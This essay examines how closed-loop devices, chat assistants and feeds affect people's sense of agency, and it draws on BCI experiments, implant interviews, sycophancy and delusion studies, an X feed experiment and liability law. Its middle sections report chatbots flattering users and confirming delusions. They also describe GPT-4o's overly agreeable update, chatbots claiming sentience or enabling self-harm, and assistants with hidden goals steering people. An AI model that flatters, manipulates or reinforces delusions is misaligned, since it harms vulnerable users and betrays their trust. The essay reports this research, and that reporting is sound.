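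In most experiments with ordinary computers, people's sense of agency weakens as the computer helps more. Limerick and colleagues describe a flight simulator in which people's estimates of the gap between a command and its result grew longer as automation increased, a sign of a weaker sense of agency. In another experiment, a computer helped people point a mouse at a target. The gap still seemed short with mild help, but not with medium or high help, even when the computer did exactly what the person intended. In a third experiment, which used a joystick, more help made the gap seem longer when people missed the target, but not when they hit it.

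*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026) found a different pattern, perhaps because success mattered there too. In the study, 30 healthy adults directed simulated kitchen robots. In the most manual mode, they steered the robot with their eyes and chose each action with brain signals. In the shared mode, they picked a destination and the robot navigated there. In the automatic mode, they only chose a food or drink.

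The manual mode gave people the most control over details, but they rated their sense of agency significantly lower in that mode. This is likely because it took the most work and performed worst, so they often failed to get what they had asked for. The modes also used different combinations of input devices, so the amount of help wasn't the only difference.

The comparison between the shared and automatic modes is less clear. PsyPost's *Brain-controlled assistive robots work best when they share the workload with users* reports that people completed 80 percent of tasks in the shared mode and 66.7 percent in the automatic one, and that the shared mode preserved a stronger sense of agency. The paper concludes only that the two modes preserved agency to a similar degree.

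*Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that users have preferred more control even though highly automatic systems can outperform them. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes a similar preference and lets users set α themselves at any point during a task. But someone who can't feel the difference between an α of 0.3 and one of 0.5 may not end up with the balance of control they want.

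A designer can also try to increase users' feeling of control without giving them more control. Kjeldsen and colleagues had 14 beginners control a virtual character. People tended to report more agency when they received continuous feedback, although the difference wasn't statistically significant, and agency ratings were unrelated to the interface's performance. The researchers suggest using continuous feedback to increase agency for people who perform poorly. Hougaard and colleagues, in *Modulating Perceived Control and Frustration with Fabricated Input in a Brain-Computer Interface*, study a bolder approach, in which the system supplies input the user didn't give. This could make a frustrating device more bearable, but it would also make the user's feeling of control a worse guide to what the device is doing.

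### What people with implants report

Researchers in laboratory tests ask people about a movement that took a few seconds, but interviewers can ask how a device affects someone's life. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with people from the first human trial of an implant that predicts epileptic seizures. Surgeons in Australia had implanted it in 15 people whose seizures didn't respond well enough to drugs. Electrodes on the surface of the brain sent recordings to a unit below the collarbone, and a hand-held device warned the person when a seizure was likely. The implant didn't stimulate the brain. After a warning, the person decided whether to take medicine, find a safe place or do nothing.

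Six of the 15 volunteered for interviews. Five spoke for about an hour each, and one answered by email. Four said the device had given them more confidence or control. One of these, Patient 6, said she could now bake and shower safely, and that the device "became me". Patient 4 ignored the warnings.

Patient 3 became depressed. Her device was "always beeping and always red", and she felt that she had no control over what she was going to do, even though the device only gave her information and left the decisions to her. She had been depressed before, and for years she had pretended that her epilepsy didn't exist. The device kept reminding her of an illness that hadn't been part of how she saw herself. Her experience was the opposite of that in the cursor experiments, where people often felt in control of something they weren't controlling.

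Gilbert and colleagues describe both women's experiences as "estrangement", a sense of having become a different person. Patient 3 felt powerless, while Patient 6 believed that nothing could stop her, which they regard as a distorted view of her abilities. That judgement seems harsh, since someone who can finally take a shower safely has good reason to feel more capable. Whether she was overconfident depends partly on how often the warnings were right, which an interview can't establish. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that first-person accounts don't show whether they are accurate, and that people may become estranged without realising it.

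The six who volunteered may also have had stronger experiences, good or bad, than the nine who didn't take part. Their accounts show that such reactions can occur, but not how common they are.

People's reactions to deep brain stimulators, which act on the brain directly, also seem to depend on how they saw themselves before surgery. Gilbert and colleagues mention an earlier study of 17 stimulator patients, in which those who had felt more alienated by their illness beforehand felt more estranged afterwards. Two people with the same device and settings could therefore disagree about whether it had changed who they were.

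*Using brain-computer interfaces* (Kögel, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) summarises a focus group and telephone interviews with 15 people who had open-loop stimulators. The interviewers asked about a hypothetical closed-loop version controlled by a brain-computer interface. Some participants welcomed the idea of controlling their own stimulation and expected to express themselves better. Others feared that the device would distort their sense of self, or that other people would attribute their behaviour to it. Experience with open-loop stimulators informed these expectations, but nobody was describing life with a closed-loop device.

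The philosopher Andreas Schönau and others emphasise that many users see themselves as active operators of their devices. This fits most of Gilbert's patients, who used or ignored the warnings as they saw fit. It fits users of self-adjusting stimulators less well, because they have fewer decisions to make. The woman in San Francisco whose implant treated her depression couldn't feel the bursts of current, so she couldn't directly monitor what it was doing. People can skilfully operate the parts of a device that they can observe and still know little about the rest.

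Long use also changes what feels normal. The paralysed man in Bertoni's study typically waited more than a second for his implant to respond. According to the researchers, he had become so used to such delays that he still felt strongly in control. This kind of adaptation makes a prosthesis usable, but it might also make a long-term user less likely to notice gradual changes in the device's behaviour.

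Detailed accounts like these are rare. Kögel and colleagues found 73 publications up to May 2017 that used surveys, interviews or similar methods to study brain-computer interfaces. Most were about people who had used one, usually in an experiment, and focused mainly on usability. Comparatively few explored how the devices affected people's experience of themselves.

### If the feeling is a poor detector

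The results from the cursor experiments allow a rough estimate of how much the feeling of control is worth as evidence. People said they felt in control on 84 percent of trials when their brain activity moved the cursor without added delay, and on 39 percent when it moved at random. If these two cases are equally likely to begin with, a "yes" means that the person really was in control with probability

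0.84 / (0.84 + 0.39) ≈ 0.68

After a "no", the probability is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.61), or about 0.21. The feeling is therefore informative but far from reliable. In Bertoni's experiment, people rated sham and real control about equally, so the feeling was almost uninformative.

The groups were small and had only recently learned to use the slow interfaces, so practised users may do better. But the random cursor moved regardless of what people wanted, which gave them a chance to notice. A machine that worked toward a separate target while giving people most of what they wanted would be harder to detect.

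Even if a company shows that people feel in control of its product, it hasn't shown that the product doesn't steer them. They might feel that way because the product follows their commands, because it helps them get what they already wanted, or because they have come to want what it provides. The last case might produce the strongest feeling of control, since the person would no longer have a reason to resist.

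People can also feel less in control when nothing is steering them, because of delay, a noisy decoder or a warning light. If a clinic switched off every implant that made someone feel this way, it would probably disable some that were doing what their users wanted. It would still have good reason to take the feeling seriously, because Patient 3's distress was harmful whatever its cause.

Changing the machine's target remains the better test, but users can help by recording what they want before the machine acts. They could then compare the result with that record, even if their goal had since changed to match what the machine gave them.

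## What is observed in chat assistants, feeds and consumer devices

Few people write down what they want before they open a feed or ask a chatbot for advice, so researchers rely mostly on conversation logs and on reports from users and patients. Experiments on live products can show what would have happened otherwise, but they are rarer.

A product counts as closed-loop steering only if it has a target, uses feedback, and moves the person's state toward the target. The feed on X (formerly Twitter) comes closest to meeting all three conditions, but only for how much people use X. The feed also changes some political opinions, though there is no evidence that those opinions were a target.

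### Handing judgement to a chat assistant

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, to let Claude decide what was right or wrong, or to hand over decisions that depended on their own values.

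A small version of Claude first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger version rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". It then summarised groups of similar conversations so researchers could look for patterns without reading private chats.

A severe risk of false belief appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two severe risks were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Risks were much more common in conversations about personal topics. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

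Some users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, sent its words almost unchanged, and came back for the next message, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Others said they were being watched or persecuted, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED".

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, or about 720, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it. In another 0.018 percent, or about 270, they had acted on Claude's advice or sent its messages in ways that seemed to go against their own values. Some of them said "it wasn't me" about messages they had sent themselves but didn't feel were their own.

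Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a likely lower bound, because people rarely return to a chatbot to say that they regret its advice. But errors by the software could also make the figures too high. If it wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076 percent. In the team's main check, over 95 percent of the software's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That check would count "severe" as a match for "moderate", so it is weak evidence that the severe rate is accurate. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

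It is also unclear whether Claude or the user was leading. In most of the conversations that risked false beliefs, users asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, and the problem usually grew as the conversation went on. Flattering agreement was much more common than invented facts. The user often brought the belief, and Claude may only have followed. The logs contain no sign that Claude was moving people toward a target, so they aren't evidence of steering.

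However, user ratings could supply a target. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which people seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average only where users had acted or judged against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. An assistant trained on the ratings alone would probably learn to confirm what people already suspect.

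Developers usually train assistants on more than raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 artificial conversations designed to invite harmful answers. They generated 32 replies to each conversation and had the preference model pick the best from larger and larger sets. The share of harmful replies among its picks barely changed, which suggests that training on its scores would have done little to reduce or increase harmful replies.

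Among conversations that users rated, the share of risky ones rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether Claude changed, whether users became more willing to confide in it, or whether different people started leaving ratings. Outsiders have had little chance to check because they mostly depend on analyses of questions the companies chose. Anthropic has piloted a programme in which three outside institutions ran their own studies of Claude's usage data.

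### The flattery update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

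OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The company called this an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs ratings, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed. The explanation fits the simulations by Williams and colleagues, in which models trained on such ratings learned to tell users what they wanted to hear.

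Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific pre-release test for flattery and went ahead because of the users' response. User approval had also helped to train the model, and a test based on approval is unlikely to catch a model that has learned to please people too well.

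The update's target was a high reward that depended partly on users' approval. Its feedback was slow, because ratings from many people shaped the next version of the model rather than the next reply to the person who gave the rating. Users' approval in the trial suggests that the model moved them toward the target. But a thumbs-up records what someone thinks of a conversation, and OpenAI did not report whether anyone became angrier or more impulsive afterwards. The episode is good evidence that training can change how a machine treats people, but much weaker evidence about how those people changed.

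### Reports of delusions

News stories use "AI psychosis" for cases in which a person's delusions begin or worsen during heavy use of a chatbot. A delusion is a belief that a person keeps despite evidence against it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, notes that "AI psychosis" isn't an established diagnosis and that the evidence so far can't show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on the subject, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on invented cases.

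*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed records. It covers 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. All 19 people treated the chatbot as sentient, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient.

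When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became much more likely to express it too within the next three messages. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in the conversation may have been more likely to become romantic. The researchers also confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56 percent of these messages, and encouraged or enabled self-harm after about 10 percent.

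These logs can't show how common such conversations are, because the researchers sought out people who had been harmed and left out logs without signs of delusion. Automatic counts can also be substantially wrong. Of the 133 messages the software flagged as containing violent thoughts, the researchers agreed about only 82.

Psychiatric records don't rely on self-selected volunteers. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a Danish study that searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness and found 38 for whom a chatbot seemed to have had harmful effects, mostly by worsening delusions. Staff had mentioned chatbots in only 181 notes, according to Futurism. Since nobody had asked every patient about chatbots, 38 is not an estimate of how many were harmed. NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026) reports that Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who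 led the study, thinks many cases go unnoticed. He also thinks greater awareness among staff probably explains part of the recent rise in recorded cases.

OpenAI estimates that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of 800 million weekly users for the same month, which would make about 560,000 people. OpenAI warns that its count includes some false alarms. The count also includes people who would have been just as ill without ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure ChatGPT's effect on users.

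Individual cases show why it is hard to establish whether a chatbot caused a person's delusions. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He began spending most evenings alone with an AI system only after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication. The chatbot may have hindered his recovery, but it could hardly have started the illness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot seemed to support his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Drugs had brought on his episode, and the chatbot was one of several things that may have made it worse.

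People have also long built delusions around the technology of their time. Moore and colleagues mention a work from 1919 on patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them, and *AI psychosis is not a new threat* mentions others who believed that the radio or television was sending them personal messages. Unlike a radio or television, a chatbot can answer a user who asks whether its messages are real, so it could plausibly strengthen a delusion in ways that older media couldn't.

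It would be unethical to assign vulnerable people to a flattering chatbot to test whether it harms them. But companies regularly release models that they consider safer. If they gave such a model to a random half of consenting users first, researchers could compare how often people in each half needed psychiatric care. OpenAI's published comparisons measure only the models' replies, not users' health. For instance, clinicians found 39 percent fewer undesirable answers from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about mental health.

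None of these reports identifies delusion as a chatbot's goal. If there was one, it was more likely the user's approval or continued use, and the delusion was a side effect of agreeing with someone who was unwell.

### Switching a feed's algorithm on and off

Experiments on feeds allow firmer conclusions. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 4,965 American users of X that ran for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. At the time, users could choose between a chronological feed, which showed posts from accounts they followed, and an algorithmic one, which reordered posts and added some from other accounts. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the two and paid them to stay on it, without X's involvement.

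About a quarter of the participants used the chronological feed before the experiment, and the rest used the algorithmic one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The table gives each effect in percentage points, compared with people who kept their original feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
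| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 (not significant) |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 (not significant) |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 (not significant) |

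Turning the algorithm on moved opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Turning it on or off did not change which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly they feel toward their own party and toward the other one.

Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional news media. It also led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the algorithm was switched off. That would explain why switching it off changed so little. It may also explain an earlier null result from Facebook and Instagram, because an experiment that only removes an algorithm can miss changes the algorithm has already made. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some users a chronological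 feed. This reduced their activity and changed the political content they saw, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

This explanation is plausible, but the two groups on X also differed from the start. The algorithmic feed was the default, so many people on the chronological feed had probably chosen to switch to it, and they may have reacted more strongly for other reasons. A better test would switch the algorithm on for one group and later switch it off for half of them. About 15 percent of participants also said they mostly hadn't kept to their assigned feed, which probably made the measured effects smaller than the real ones.

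The evidence that the feed meets the three conditions is strongest for engagement. Its target is probably to keep people active, it is personalised, and measured engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations when the algorithm was on. It is less clear that the political shift was a target. An earlier study found that the platform's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different owners, so the tilt could be a by-product of ranking for something else. Comparing the feed with the algorithm on and off can't settle this, because it changes everything about the ranking at once.

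Another recent experiment, which Gauthier and colleagues describe briefly, came closer to changing the target alone. A browser extension moved posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party up or down within X's algorithmic feed. This did change affective polarisation. The two results are compatible, since X's ordinary algorithm changes many kinds of content and some of the effects may cancel out. The extension selected posts by what they expressed, so it could influence people's feelings in a chosen direction without measuring them.

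### Headbands that answer brain rhythms with sound

Elemind and FRENZ make headbands that read EEG through the skin and respond with sound. Elemind's is meant to help people fall asleep and tracks the alpha rhythm, a brain wave of about 8 to 12 cycles per second. This rhythm is strong when people rest awake with their eyes closed and fades as they fall asleep. People with insomnia tend to have more of it.

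The headband plays a very short burst of noise in every cycle of the wave. The brain's response to a sound takes about 62 milliseconds to appear, so the software starts each burst early enough for the response to arrive at a trough. At ten cycles per second, for example, the burst has to begin a little more than half a cycle before the trough. The designers hoped this timing would weaken the rhythm and bring sleep sooner.

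In *A randomized controlled trial of alpha phase-locked auditory stimulation*, Bressler, Neely and colleagues (2024) tested the headband in people's homes. Each person used it for four nights with sound and four nights without, in random order. On average, they fell asleep about ten minutes sooner with the sound, after 25 minutes instead of 36. With so few people, the true average reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 18 minutes.

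All four authors worked for Elemind, so the trial was not independent. Of the 100 people who enrolled, 54 completed it, and the final analysis included only 21, mainly because 30 of the others had poor recordings. The people who scored the recordings didn't know which nights had sound, but the sleepers obviously did, although Veeva lists the trial as double-blind. The sleepers reported no significant difference in how quickly they fell asleep or how well they slept, and wrist monitors found no increase in total sleep.

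Comparison with silent nights also can't show whether the headband needs to read the brain at all. The sound included gentle rain, which might help some people relax, and steady noise might work as well as noise timed to a brain wave. A fairer comparison would play the same bursts at random moments, as some trials of brain implants do. The same test would be just as useful for FRENZ, because results for one company's method of timing sounds don't carry over to another's.

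Elemind's headband clearly has a target that the user shares. The user's state probably moves toward it, though the trial can't show how much of this is due to the timing of the sound. The feedback is only partial. The headband uses each reading to time the next burst of sound, but in the trial the sound continued for 30 minutes whether or not the person was getting sleepier.

Elemind sells the headband as a wellness product, and US regulators have not cleared it to diagnose or treat sleep disorders, according to Sleep Review. The founders had worked on suppressing tremors with electrical stimulation from outside the skull. MIT News reports that they turned to sleep first because it was a "less regulated space".

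## Who is responsible, and what the law requires

Suppose a woman called Ruth has a self-adjusting stimulator for severe depression that works like the one in San Francisco. It detects a marker in her amygdala and responds with short bursts of current that she can't feel. The company that owns the adjustment software sends out an update that lowers the threshold for stimulation. Three weeks later Ruth, who has always been careful with money, lends $40,000 to a man she met at a trade fair, and he disappears. She says she had reasons for the loan and felt entirely herself when she made it.

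The man committed the fraud, but four other parties had some part in Ruth's decision.

| | What they knew | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Her reasons and how she felt, but not when the current flowed | Whether to lend, and whether to ask for the stimulator to be switched off |
| Her clinician | Ruth's history and symptom scores, but not what the update did | The daily limit on bursts, and how often to see her |
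| The implant's maker | How the hardware behaves, and the results of its trials | Whether to accept the update, and what to warn patients about |
| The software's owner | Exactly how the new threshold works, but nothing about Ruth | The threshold, for every patient at once |

Fairclough (2023), in *Neuroadaptive Technology and the Self*, calls closed-loop technology that reads its user's brain "a machine with an agenda". When it acts, the user has to ask "was that me?" or "was that you?" Ruth saw no reason to ask, but the cursor experiments suggest that her feeling of being herself is weak evidence about who acted.

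### Whether the device caused the loan

Nobody can rerun Ruth's March without the update, so the best evidence would come from comparing many patients. Suppose that people with the old threshold make one reckless loan per 100 patient-years, and that similar people with the new threshold make four. If the update never prevents such a loan, the share of reckless loans that it caused is

(4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75

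A civil court that asks whether the update more likely than not caused a patient's loss could reasonably find that it did. If the rate had risen only from 1 to 1.5, the update would have caused a third of the losses, but every patient who sued on those figures alone would lose in court.

These rates are invented, since the depression trials didn't track decisions like Ruth's. Until makers collect such figures, whoever knows least about the device will usually have to prove what it did.

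### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when learning machines cause harm, there is sometimes nobody to hold responsible. On the usual view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they could have predicted and controlled it. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict its behaviour, and blaming the machine makes no sense either.

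Matthias's argument doesn't fit Ruth's case well, because a company chose the new threshold and could have tested it. People also set the thresholds in the stimulators that researchers have tried so far. The argument applies better to an implant that keeps revising its own policy, which remains a hypothetical hazard.

Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a responsibility gap depends on human choices, not on how complex the technology is. A company that sells a device whose behaviour it can't predict at least knows that it can't. Someone who lets a half-trained dog off the lead is responsible if it bites a child, even without having foreseen which child. This argument is weaker when a company has tested its device thoroughly and warned its patients, but the device still causes harm that nobody could have expected. In that case perhaps nobody deserves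 blame, as with many accidents.

Blame is only one kind of responsibility. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish it from the duty to explain one's actions and the duty to prevent harm. The software's owner might deserve no blame for Ruth's loss but still owe her an explanation of what the update did. The owner would also have to watch for the same problem in other patients.

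A law can also make a company pay compensation for a defective product without proof of carelessness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does this for software as well as hardware, and it takes account of a product's ability to keep learning after sale. It applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not purely financial losses, so it probably wouldn't return Ruth's $40,000. In the United States, the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) blocks most state lawsuits over the safety of devices that have passed the regulator's full approval process. The remaining gap in these cases comes from decisions by legislators and judges, which supports Johnson's argument.

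Blaming the implant can also harm Ruth. If her family and her bank treat every surprising decision as a symptom, she loses some of her standing to make decisions at all. In *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, Richter (2026) discusses a related puzzle about a good person who is brainwashed into doing wrong. The person acts on their own beliefs and desires, yet most people wouldn't hold them morally responsible. Ruth's case is milder, because a lift in mood may have made the stranger's offer more attractive without supplying her reasons for accepting it.

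### More control, more responsibility

An obvious remedy would be to tell patients more and let them decide. Philipp Kellmeyer and colleagues examined this in a 2016 paper on closed-loop medical devices, autonomy and accountability. Richter draws on their example of an implant that predicts epileptic seizures. If the implant only warns the patient, she keeps the decision but also has to take the safest action. If it gives her medicine automatically, she has less to decide and less responsibility.

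One of the women Gilbert and colleagues interviewed ignored her implant's warnings. If she had driven during an alert and caused a crash, the warning would have counted against her. A maker could therefore add alerts partly to shift responsibility onto patients. An alert that sounds all day, or that a frightened person can't act on, doesn't give patients enough control to justify holding them responsible.

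Kellmeyer and colleagues noted that nobody had yet worked out when a person should be able to override a medical device and when the device should override the person. Richter suggests that the device should act when the patient has no time to gather information, especially if other people are in danger, and that the patient should be able to prevent the action when there is time to understand the consequences. This is sensible for seizures, which develop quickly and which patients want to stop. It gives less guidance about mood, where patients usually have time to decide but the stimulation may affect their decision.

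### When treatment changes the wish to stop it

Rainey and Erden (2020), in *Correcting the Brain?*, compare using closed-loop stimulation with going for a drive. A driver who regrets setting out can turn back, but a person whose device maintains a mental state may find it harder to change course, because the device keeps reinforcing the choice somebody made when setting it up. For example, a stimulator that keeps someone content may also make them content with the stimulator. Rainey and Erden worry that this could leave the initial decision "sealed off from revision".

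A similar thing happens with any treatment that works. Someone whose antidepressant has helped them enjoy life again seldom wants to stop taking it, and few people would call that a trap. The worry becomes serious when the person would object to the treatment if they could consider it without its influence.

But the untreated state isn't a neutral basis for judgment either, because depression can make a person feel that no treatment is worth the trouble. If Ruth wants the device whether it is on or off, her clinician has good reason to continue. If she rejects it in both states, her clinician has good reason to stop. If she wants it only while it is on, the device may be causing her approval, or depression may be causing her refusal when it is off, and her answers alone can't show which. Carroll and colleagues had the same difficulty choosing which version of a recommender system's user should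 judge the result.

Richter recounts the real case of a 62-year-old Dutch man who had to make such a choice. The stimulator that treated his Parkinson's disease left him in a permanent manic state that drugs couldn't control. His doctors considered him unable to give informed consent with the stimulator on, so they asked him to choose while it was off, when he was competent but severely disabled. According to the original report by Albert Leentjens and colleagues, he chose to live with the stimulator on, in a psychiatric hospital.

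His stimulator ran constantly and did not adjust itself, but the problem of consent is the same. The man's choice wasn't sealed in Rainey and Erden's sense, because he made it with the current off and knew what the current did to him. The doctors could ask him only because they could switch the stimulator off and its effect faded. If a device's effects outlasted the current, or if nobody ever paused it, doctors would have no such chance to ask.

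Richter suggests that patients could record in advance what they want to happen if they become unable to decide. But he thinks removing an implant because of a change in personality would be too intrusive, even if the patient had asked for it beforehand. This is a strong objection to surgery against someone's present wishes, but a much weaker one to a pause of a few days that the patient agreed to before treatment began.

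### Support from people and from devices

The arguments so far treat outside influence as a threat to agency. Sara Goering and colleagues instead give a relational account in *Staying in the Loop* (2017), a paper on stimulators for psychiatric illness. They argue that nobody exercises agency alone. People rely on friends to remind them of their plans, talk them out of bad ideas and tell them when they aren't acting like themselves. A device could similarly strengthen a person's agency, or it could undermine it as a domineering partner does.

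This view improves the question about Ruth, which becomes whether the implant helps her pursue and revise her own goals. Her dependence on it no longer counts against her, any more than dependence on a good friend would. The view also gives her family a role that the table left out, since a sister might have noticed the change in her spending weeks before a clinic appointment.

The comparison between a device and a friend has limits, though. A friend who cheers Ruth up knows whether she has just lost her job or is on her way to a funeral. Andreas Schönau and colleagues illustrate this with an invented patient, Cora, whose stimulator treats her depression automatically and so may also treat appropriate grief. Richter adds that researchers struggle to distinguish ordinary sadness from clinical depression even in the brain, so more data from Cora's amygdala may not solve the problem. Ruth can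 also argue with a friend, who has to give reasons and may feel ashamed of bad advice. Because an implant can't give reasons or feel ashamed, the people responsible for it have to.

### Autonomy as the starting point

Schönau and colleagues treat agency as more basic than autonomy, because a device can affect someone's ability to act at all before anyone asks whether the action was autonomous. Richter argues for the reverse. Behaviour counts as an action, in his view, only if the person can take a stance on it as their own. He therefore wants autonomy to be the founding concept for judging brain-computer interfaces, ahead of separate values such as privacy and safety. He divides it into three levels, which he takes from the philosopher Christoph Hubig:

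| Level | What it involves | How far people may delegate it |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Choosing the means to a fixed goal | Almost completely, within limits |
| Strategic | Choosing or ranking goals within a wider aim | Partly, if people can intervene and stop it |
| Moral | Recognising a principle as one's own reason to act | Not at all |

Ruth's stimulator works at the operational level when it decides to deliver a burst based on a reading. A version that decided to make her more energetic but less calm would be working at the strategic level. Richter would accept either kind of delegation if it preserved or increased Ruth's autonomy and she could understand, question and interrupt the device's choices about goals.

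The levels are useful for designers to check. But the table's source describes delegating *responsibility* to systems, while Richter concludes that only patients, clinicians, researchers and developers can be responsible. These views are compatible if a system takes over the task and people remain responsible for it.

It is harder to know whether autonomy has increased. Ruth can leave the house and work again, so she can act on many more of her goals, but she may also be less cautious about strangers. Richter's principle puts autonomy first, so researchers know what to measure, but it doesn't settle a case like Ruth's because it doesn't explain how to weigh these changes. He acknowledges that studies of patients are needed to make the principle testable.

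### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a test for the whole arrangement of people and machine in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They had weapons and self-driving cars mainly in mind. "Control" here means that people govern the machine, which doesn't require anyone to operate it at each moment. The test has two conditions:

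- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who helped to design or use the system understands what it can do, and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Ruth's implant responds to her reasons only through its marker. As long as the marker follows her depression, the implant does roughly what she would ask of it. At a funeral, or after an update that triggers bursts when she is already cheerful, the implant still follows its rule but no longer responds to her reasons.

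Tracing seems easier to satisfy, because an engineer at the software company understands the threshold and can accept responsibility for it. But the engineer doesn't know Ruth, and the clinician who does know her is unaware of the threshold. A company could formally meet the condition by naming one well-informed employee who never meets patients. For an implant, it seems reasonable to require that someone who knows the patient also understands each change to the device and can refuse it. Ruth's case has not met this stricter condition since the update.

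The tracking condition also leaves open whose reasons a system should respond to. A feed that keeps people scrolling may respond very well to the reasons of the company that runs it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the reasons of the people who design and deploy a system, which makes sense for a weapon, because its target has no say in how it is used. When a machine acts on its own user, the condition protects that user only if the user's reasons take priority.

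### A duty of loyalty

A fiduciary is someone, such as a doctor or a lawyer, whom the law requires to act for another person's benefit. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) propose similar duties for AI models that interpret brain signals and act on them. The duty of loyalty would require the system to serve the user and not a third party. The duty of care would require competence and caution, and the duty of confidentiality would protect what the signals reveal.

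Their main argument is about unequal knowledge. A client can't easily check a lawyer's work, which is one reason the law demands loyalty from lawyers. Users of brain-reading devices are in a weaker position because they can't observe how a model interprets their signals. Data protection law mostly controls who sees those signals. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that it does little to prevent a system from nudging people without their awareness or gradually changing how their brains respond.

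They warn that such systems could shape a choice within milliseconds, before the user is aware of it. No experiment has shown a device steering a specific choice this way, and they accept that current models can't read arbitrary thoughts. But the case for a duty of loyalty doesn't depend on speed. The assistants that Sabour and colleagues tested had hidden goals and steered people at the pace of ordinary conversation. A duty of loyalty would have forbidden a company to use those assistants on customers, so limiting the duty to brain signals seems hard to justify.

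Lina Khan and David Pozen raised one difficulty with the proposal in 2019, when they opposed an earlier plan to make online platforms fiduciaries for their users' data. They argued that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders. A firm that earns money from its users' attention can't fully serve both shareholders and users. A statute could give users priority, but it would then have to change how the firm makes money, not just how its model behaves.

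The other difficulty is deciding what loyalty requires when the user changes. Ruth might give three different instructions before the implant, in March and after the loss. A human trustee faces this too, but doesn't usually apply an electrical current to the client's brain. Loyalty would still rule out the clearest abuses, such as choosing a threshold because cheerful patients renew their subscriptions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also want to build the duties into the technology, but a model can't pay damages, so a company has to owe those duties.

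### The European ban on manipulation

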